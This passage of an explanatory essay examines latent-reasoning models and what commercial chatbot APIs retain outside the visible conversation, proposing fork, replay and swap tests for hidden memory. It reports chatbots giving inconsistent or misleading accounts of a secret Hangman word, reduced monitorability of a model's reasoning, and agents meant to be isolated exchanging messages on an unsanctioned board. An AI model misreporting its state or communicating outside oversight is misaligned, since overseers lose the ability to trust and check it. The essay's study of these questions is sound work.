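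They emphasise this result for logic, but their arithmetic results are almost as unfavourable to the thoughts. Across four combinations of model and method, using thoughts ranged from 5.9 points better than answering immediately to 2.4 points worse. Written reasoning beat thoughts in all four cases, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. So the same architecture can depend on its thoughts after one kind of training and do nearly as well without them after another.

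### Reading the thoughts

Researchers can try to translate a thought into words by applying the model's usual final step to it and listing the highest-scoring tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. In Coconut, the tokens listed at successive positions included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudoku and in total.

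To find out how often this happens, they wrote a program that searches backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution. Every intermediate result had to appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens, after the numbers used to compute it. When numbers from the question also counted as inputs, the program found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and in 24% to 36% of those they answered incorrectly. As a control, the program looked for five solutions taken from unrelated problems and found at least one 2% to 8% of the time.

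In a further test, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded step changed to match. When each step had to pass all three checks, they could verify a full solution for 67% of the problems that Coconut based on GPT-2 answered correctly. For Coconut based on the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

These readings show that the thoughts contain relevant arithmetic, but not that feeding vectors back into the model produces it. Aswal and colleagues looked for the same kind of pattern in models without feedback, and one of these, the pause-token model, produced correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI did. Its pause tokens are the same for every question, but the network can still compute partial sums at those positions from the question.

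The search pattern on ProsQA didn't require feedback either. Aswal and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to the categories at each distance from the starting point. Coconut's probabilities shifted towards the correct branch with each thought, as Hao and colleagues had found, but so did the pause-token model's. The mixed-schedule version, which feeds its vectors back, showed the opposite trend. The training schedule therefore affected this pattern more than the feedback did.

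Aswal and colleagues write in their introduction that such patterns appear "even in untrained models". Their results don't support this if "untrained" means the original GPT-2, which scored near zero on both measures. One of the arithmetic patterns did appear in a GPT-2 model that had learned to reason in words but had no latent training.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because their controls rule out different mistakes. One control uses solutions from unrelated problems to test whether the decoding method would find a solution in almost anything. The other uses pause tokens to test whether a pattern depends on feedback. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also say that their evidence is correlational. *The Weight of Silence* applies a causal test to chess, and its subtitle favours the model's weights over the idea of thoughts as a scratchpad.

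### Changing the thoughts

To see whether the answers depend on the thoughts, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from a run on one question into a run on another with a different answer. They measured how far this moved the second run's output towards the first. Their score is

1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched),

where KL is the distance from the first run's output. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the first output, and 0 means they had no effect.

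On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect, while copying the activations for the question strongly restored the output. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together had the largest effect in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, even though the question still came from the second run. Copying a single thought had only a small effect.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, give a more favourable account. They conclude that thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps and that the early ones are "critical causal hubs". A simple linear map could convert the thoughts into vectors resembling those of written steps. Their interventions had these effects:

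| Intervention | Answers that changed | Average change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought towards the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |

The first two rows are weak support for calling early thoughts critical. Almost nine in ten answers stayed the same without any thoughts, and restoring the first one prevented only two percentage points of the changes. The edits in the next two rows had a larger effect, and the gradient edit multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 2.8 on a typical problem. But Chang and colleagues calculated the direction of that edit from the correct answer, so the result shows that the model's output is sensitive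 to the vector, not that the vector was guiding the answer before the edit.

Aswal and colleagues found this combination on ProsQA. Coconut kept its accuracy without its thoughts, but enlarging their most sensitive directions many times over changed its answers more often than enlarging random directions did. On arithmetic, both changed answers about equally often. Experiments therefore need to compare edits with random ones of the same size, and even a successful edit can't show that the model normally relies on the thoughts.

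The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to a swap. Chang and colleagues call it "plan transfer" because, by their measure, transplanting the thoughts moved 48.3% of cases in the donor's direction, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But the transplanted thoughts changed only 2.5% of answers, while the written reasoning changed 95.0%. If a plan did transfer, it rarely changed the answer.

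Part of the disagreement comes from the models. Coconut and CODI can use both the question and the thoughts when they answer, and each training method can produce a model that relies on the two to different degrees. Using a model that no longer has access to the question when it answers removes this ambiguity.

### Answering from the vectors alone

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five small transformers from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style puzzles. One answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one used pause tokens. The other two used six continuous thoughts. The "full" version could still read the question when it answered. The "bottleneck" version could read the question while producing the thoughts, but had to answer from the thoughts alone.

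The training puzzles had chains of three to six links. On new puzzles of this length, the pause-token model was almost as accurate as the two latent models. Cheng and Zhang then tested chains of seven to twelve links. On these, the latent models were clearly the most accurate, with the bottleneck version slightly better than the other, and the model that wrote proofs was the least accurate.

In the training puzzles, fewer statements tended to lead to the correct category than to the wrong one, a side effect of how ProsQA puzzles are generated. Models could use this difference as a shortcut. Cheng and Zhang altered it without changing the correct answer, and found that the accuracy of the immediate-answer and pause-token models depended strongly on it, while the latent models were much less affected. They also used a different method to generate the longer puzzles, so some models may have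 failed on those because the shortcut no longer worked, rather than because of their length.

The shortcut may also explain why Aswal and colleagues, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe, could remove the thoughts on ProsQA with so little effect. If a model can guess the right category from such features of the question, it doesn't need to follow the chain step by step.

Cheng and Zhang tested how the model uses its thoughts by giving it pairs of puzzles. They made the second puzzle in each pair by swapping the endpoints of two links in the first, at a chosen distance from the start, which reversed the correct answer. They then replaced one thought in the run on the first puzzle with the corresponding thought from the run on the second, let the model compute the remaining thoughts, and checked whether it gave the second puzzle's answer.

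If the thoughts carry out a search that moves outward from the start, a change near the start should affect early thoughts, and a change farther away should affect only later ones. The bottleneck model clearly showed this pattern. The full latent model showed it less clearly, and the pause-token model didn't show it at all.

They also looked for the parts of the network that perform the search. Eight of the bottleneck model's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks were enough to reproduce 90.9% of its choices on new puzzles, compared with 55.8% for eight random components. One attention head performs much of the search. Given a statement "A is B", it uses A to find the statement and retrieves B, which the network then adds to the next thought. In the eight-component network, transplanting a thought raised the share of answers that followed the donor by up to 63.9 percentage points, close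 to the 69.9 points for the full model.

This is much stronger evidence for a working search than the patterns in Coconut's probabilities. But it comes from four-layer models trained on one artificial task, with a bottleneck that forces the model to put everything it needs into its thoughts. A large language model that can still read the question does not have to do this. Cheng and Zhang's latent models also learned from questions and answers alone, whereas Coconut learned from written solutions and scored only 76.1% on ProsQA without that training schedule.

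### Which experiments could reveal extra information?

The experiments on continuous thoughts test whether unwritten computation influences the answer, but not whether the model holds information beyond its transcript, because the prompt determines the thoughts in Coconut, CODI, and Cheng and Zhang's models. This is true even of the bottleneck model, whose answer depends entirely on six vectors that do not appear in the text.

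A strict swap test would be useless here, because two runs with the same visible transcript have identical thoughts. Cheng and Zhang therefore took their replacement thoughts from a different puzzle. This creates a mismatch between the question and the thoughts, as the edited boards did in Othello-GPT, and shows what the answer depends on.

The recolouring test with BDH-CQ involves extra information only for an observer who sees the new sequence without the demonstrations. Swapping the memories of two runs with different colour rules would show whether the memory carries the rule. If it does, each run's answers should follow the memory it received, even though the visible sequence stays the same.

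Recurrent depth is the only one of these designs in which a strict swap test could find information that the full log doesn't determine. A researcher could ask the model to think of a number, run the same conversation twice from different starting noise with a scripted reply, and swap the two caches before asking for the number. If the next-token probabilities swapped with them, the noise would have influenced a choice stored in the cache. Geiping and colleagues saw similar trajectories from different starting states, which makes this unlikely, but they compared the paths of the working state, not the model's answers about a secret.

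## What deployed systems keep outside the visible conversation

Anyone who runs Coconut or the recurrent-depth model can replay every vector. Outsiders can inspect much less of a commercial chatbot, because the company decides what text the model receives on each turn and how much of it to show. OpenAI explains its rules in its developer guides and changed an important one in 2026.

### Hidden reasoning and the next turn

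Developers' software sends text to OpenAI's models and receives replies through an API (application programming interface). Before replying, a reasoning model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens. OpenAI doesn't give developers this text, although it charges for it and reports its length. In an example from the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response used 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the developer could read at most 162.

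Hidden reasoning consists of ordinary tokens. According to the blog post *What is reasoning*, a model learns in training where to put them. The gpt-oss models, for example, learn to produce a sequence of tokens that switches to an "analysis" channel. Because anyone can download these models, developers can read their reasoning in full. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users, partly because it could reveal the developer's instructions.

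A model's reasoning text can hold a secret from one turn to the next only if the model reads it again. Baldelli and colleagues argued that chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns, citing OpenAI documentation they consulted in November 2025. They were right about OpenAI's rule at the time. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the same rule for the older o3 and o4-mini models: each new turn includes the earlier messages and visible replies but not the reasoning. The rule still applied to GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

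Even then, OpenAI treated tool calls differently from new messages. In a tool call, a model outputs an instruction for the developer's software, such as to look up a word, and stops until the result comes back. OpenAI recommended that developers send back all the reasoning since the user's last message so that the model could continue from where it stopped. Suppose a model hosting Hangman chose "planet" in its reasoning and then checked the spelling with a dictionary tool. If the developer followed the recommendation, "planet" would still be in the model's context when the result arrived, but not when the user guessed the next letter.

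As of November 2026, models released before GPT-5.6 still read only the current turn's reasoning by default, while GPT-5.6 models also read any available reasoning from earlier turns. Developers can choose either behaviour on models that support both, and each response shows which one applied. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among GPT-6's supported features.

A GPT-5.6 model with the default setting is therefore not a public-only chat agent as defined in the theorem by Baldelli and colleagues. If it chooses a word in its reasoning, it can read that word on the next turn. This doesn't guarantee a consistent game, because the model might never choose a word or might ignore the one it chose. But in the Hangman experiments, retained reasoning was usually enough to keep the game consistent.

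These guides describe OpenAI's API, so they don't show what the ChatGPT app keeps. They also don't apply to Gemini or Claude, since Google and Anthropic set their own rules.

### When the model loses its earlier reasoning

A developer can let OpenAI store the reasoning or can keep it in encrypted form and send it back with the next request. In the second case the developer holds the text without being able to read it. In November 2026 OpenAI gave several conditions under which its system removes this reasoning from the model's input:

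- The developer switches to another model family, such as from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.5, or to a less capable model in the same family.
- The request comes from a different organisation, or from a different user in another workspace.
- The model is GPT-6.2 or later, and the developer has changed something that came before the reasoning.
- The model is GPT-6.2 or later, and the identifier for the end user has changed.

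OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. They can also delete information hidden from the user, such as the secret word in a game of Hangman. If an app switches from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.5 mid-game, the new model receives the board and the guesses but not the word, and the user may see no sign of the change.

The third condition could mislead a researcher who edits the result of an earlier tool call to find out whether a later answer depends on it. On GPT-6.2, the edit also removes any reasoning that came after that result. If the answer changes, either the edited fact or the missing reasoning could be the cause. Deleting a whole item from the history doesn't by itself trigger this removal. Researchers can check for it because the API can report which reasoning it has removed and why.

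Users and developers may also see a summary of the reasoning, but this is a separate text and can leave out a crucial word. OpenAI gives an example of a summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and the idea of adding "a hint of that charm", but the reply is "The capital of France is Paris." A reader couldn't work out the exact wording of the model's reasoning from the summary and the reply.

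### Compaction and stored records

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. OpenAI handles this with compaction, which replaces much of the conversation with a shorter encrypted item. In November 2026, OpenAI said this item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into later turns and is not meant for people to read. Developers can set compaction to run automatically once the conversation passes a chosen length, such as 200,000 tokens.

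A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier, more detailed version of the documentation. According to that version, the user's messages stay word for word, while the encrypted item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning, and preserves the model's "latent understanding". That phrase could suggest saved activations, but OpenAI also says the model produces a "summary", which suggests written text. If it is text, OpenAI could replay the conversation from its own records in the ordinary way.

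After compaction, the visible chat omits the encrypted item and may include old replies that are no longer in the model's input. A fresh copy given the whole visible chat would therefore receive different input from the original, and either difference could cause a mismatch in a replay test.

The encrypted item can also preserve the model's access to tools. If a developer adds a tool during a conversation, such as a function called `lookup_ticket`, automatic compaction saves the tool's description in the item. The model can then call the function later, even if the developer has dropped the message that introduced it. If the developer requests compaction manually, the item doesn't include the description. Two conversations that look the same to a user could therefore differ in which tools the model can call.

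OpenAI also keeps each response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, according to its *Conversation state* in November 2026. Developers can create a "conversation", which stores messages, tool calls and tool results without the 30-day limit. An app can return to it later from another session or device, so the model may have earlier context even in a new chat window.

Even with this storage, the model gets its information about past turns by processing them as input. When a developer continues a stored chain of responses, OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens again. This is consistent with a plain transformer, in which the past affects the present through tokens that the system supplies on each turn.

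The table compares what different parties can see in OpenAI's API, as of November 2026. The developer's app also affects what an end user sees.

| Content | End user | Developer | Model on the next user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, though compaction may replace some |
| Reasoning, before GPT-5.6 | Summary at most | Summary and encrypted text | No, by default |
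| Reasoning, GPT-5.6 | Summary at most | Summary and encrypted text | Yes, by default |
| Calls to the developer's tools | If the app shows them | Yes | Yes, though compaction may replace them |
| Compaction item | No | Encrypted text only | Yes |

### Three games of Hangman

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played a short game of Hangman with each of three commercial chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. In the first of three messages, they asked the chatbot to think of a word and show only the blanks. In the second, they asked whether the word contained an A. In the third, they told the chatbot to be completely honest about whether it could see the word anywhere in the conversation, and to admit that it didn't have one if it couldn't.

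ChatGPT showed five blanks and answered that there was no A. Claude announced that its word had seven letters and answered that there was an A. After the third message, both replied that they had no stored word. ChatGPT described its earlier claim that it was thinking of a word as "role-play", and Claude offered to write the word in the chat instead.

Baldelli and colleagues call the chatbots' behaviour "deceptive compliance" because all three kept playing until challenged. But the games with ChatGPT and Claude contain no direct evidence that the chatbots hadn't chosen a word. A player with "house" in mind would also say that there was no A. The researchers didn't branch these conversations to look for conflicting answers, so the evidence against the two chatbots comes from what they said when challenged and from the documentation.

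The Gemini game is better evidence because the word in the summaries of its reasoning was "GALAXY" in the first turn and "JUNGLE" in the second. The second summary also included the claim that Gemini had not changed its word.

The third message produced more contradictions. In one part of the new summary, the earlier turn hadn't involved knowing a word, but in a later part, Gemini had forgotten the word. According to the reply, Gemini had never checked guesses against one specific word, only against any word that fitted the board. Yet in the summary for the previous turn, Gemini had named "JUNGLE" and rejected the A because that word doesn't contain one. If the summaries are accurate, Gemini chose a word in each of the first two turns and lost the first one between turns, rather than improvising without any word.

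### What a chatbot can know about its own memory

A model's statements about its memory, like everything else it writes, come from its weights and the text in its context. The model can report on stored material only if that material, or a description of it, is in its context. Engineers can change what a product stores without retraining the model. For example, a developer can turn persisted reasoning on or off with one setting, which leaves the model's general beliefs about chatbots unchanged.

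A model is more reliable when it reports whether a word appears in the text it is reading. In Shkolnikov's experiments, models almost always named a secret correctly when it was in their context. So "I can't see a word" is reasonable evidence about the present context, provided the question doesn't push the model towards that answer, but poor evidence about earlier reasoning the system has removed or a file the model hasn't opened. For example, when Gemini gave its two accounts of its first turn, it could no longer read what it had written there.

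Claude went further and claimed that it had no hidden way to take notes within a conversation. Whether that is true depends on the software around the model. Baldelli and colleagues gave their agents private notes, so the same claim from any of those agents would have been false. A chatbot that says it has a hidden memory is no more reliable, since training on stories and product descriptions could produce that claim too.

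The wording of the third message weakens the evidence further because it asks for an admission, which a chatbot may give whether or not it has a store. A denial is evidence against a store only to the extent that chatbots without one deny having it more often than chatbots with one. A better test would ask a neutral question, such as "Is there a secret word you can read at the moment?", with persisted reasoning on in half the runs and off in the rest. If denials were equally common in both halves, they would not be evidence for or against a store.

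The experiments on injected concepts tested whether a model could detect a change to its activations. A database that the model hasn't queried doesn't change its activations, so the experiments don't support these statements.

### Reasoning text as a store and as an explanation

A tester with the full reasoning text would still have to check whether it reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does. Text can be unfaithful either because it has no effect on the answer or because it affects the answer but leaves out other causes.

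In experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Mouseli and Moayedi, swapping the written reasoning often changed what the model did. But Jo's car-wash question and the probes of Cox and colleagues suggest that the answer is sometimes largely settled before the reasoning begins. Predicting the answer early doesn't prove that the later text has no effect, because the model might still need that text to reach the answer it was already likely to give.

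These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and questions. For a secret word, the reasoning only has to contain the word and control the later answers, even if it doesn't explain why the model chose "planet". A swap test can check this directly, even if the model invented its stated reason for the choice, as it did for the random draws in Shkolnikov's experiment.

Causes missing from the text matter much more to someone who uses it to watch for misbehaviour. OpenAI mentions universal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's full activity, including its chains of thought. In September 2026 it also reported reduced monitorability in that model, meaning its written reasoning is less useful for checking what the model is doing.

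### State that several agents share

Agents can also affect one another through tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

When agents share a message board, someone who reads only one agent's transcript could miss much of what shaped its behaviour. A complete log of the agent's tool calls includes the text of any message it has opened. Unopened messages are outside the transcript, and other agents can still change or add to the board. Two copies of the agent could have identical logs until they open the board, then act differently because they find different messages there.

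A fresh copy given only the agent's transcript may therefore not repeat the agent's next steps. To reproduce them, the tester would have to restore the board as it was at that moment and stop other agents from changing it during the test. The same goes for a shared folder, a database or a website.

### What an outside tester can do

A user with only a chat window can regenerate the reply that reveals the secret and compare the answers. Widely different answers would be strong evidence that the product isn't using a stored secret. If the answers agree, the user can't tell whether the secret came from retained reasoning, a compaction item, a saved memory from another chat, or the model's fixed preference for a word.

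A developer can do a proper fork test on GPT-5.6 by starting a game, storing the first response, and sending several separate requests that all continue from it. Half of the requests let the model read its earlier reasoning, and the other half don't. The visible conversation is the same in every branch. If the branches with reasoning all give the same word and the others give different words, the word must be in the hidden reasoning.

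The developer should repeat this over many games, because models pick some words more often than others. Suppose a model without a stored word names "planet" 60% of the time. Ten branches would all name it in only 0.6% of games, since 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. But if the model names it 99% of the time, ten branches will all name it in about 90% of games, even without a stored word. The developer can also check how many reasoning tokens the first response used. If it used none, there was no hidden reasoning in which to record a word.

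The replay test is harder to run because it compares next-token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't let developers obtain these probabilities, or set the temperature, while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. Developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so they can't run the test on it. They could estimate the probabilities by sending the same request many times, but 1,000 runs would still leave a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, which would hide small differences.

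A swap test may be possible without reading the hidden text. A developer could ask a model to think of a word and reply only "Ready", then repeat this until two runs seem to hold different words. Each run would produce an encrypted reasoning item after the same message. The developer would then swap the two items and ask for the word again. OpenAI's published conditions don't obviously rule this out if the model, organisation and user identifier stay the same, but the developer would have to check that the system hadn't removed the swapped items. If swapping the items also swapped the answers, the model would be keeping something beyond the transcript the developer can read, though not beyond what OpenAI can read if it has access to the reasoning.

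In its Hangman game, Gemini suggested another method, which was to print a hash of the word so that the user could check at the end that the word hadn't changed. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to turn back into it. As a test of memory, this method has two weaknesses. The user could find the word early by hashing every word in a dictionary, and the hash wouldn't help the model remember the word, since the model can't reverse it.

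A long random string would solve the first problem. The product would use a program to generate the string, add it to the word, and print their combined hash. At the end of the game, it would reveal both. If they matched the hash, that would show the product had kept the string somewhere outside the visible chat, because nobody could realistically recover it from the hash. The user would still have to check the revealed word against all the answers, since a product could store one word and answer according to another.

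### Records that a provider would have to release

To replay a conversation properly, a tester needs the exact input that the model received on each turn. Most of the necessary records are simple to name:

- **All instructions, turn by turn.** In OpenAI's API, some instructions apply only to the request that contains them, so the first turn's instructions may be absent from the second.
- **The hidden reasoning in readable form**, with a record of which parts the model could read on each later turn.
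- **Any compaction item in readable form**, and a list of the messages it replaced.
- **The contents of memories, files and shared tools** at the point where the test begins.
- **The model version and settings.** These include the reasoning effort actually used. OpenAI lets developers change the effort during a conversation, but the response continues to report the original setting.
- **Next-token probabilities**, along with enough repeated runs to show how much rounding and batch size affect them.

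A swap test also requires a way to put one run's hidden material into another run without the system removing it. A provider may have good reasons not to publish raw reasoning or users' saved data, but it could let an independent tester submit pairs of conversations. The provider would swap the hidden parts on its own servers and return the answers from both the swapped and the unchanged runs. The tester could then see whether the answers changed with the hidden material without reading it.
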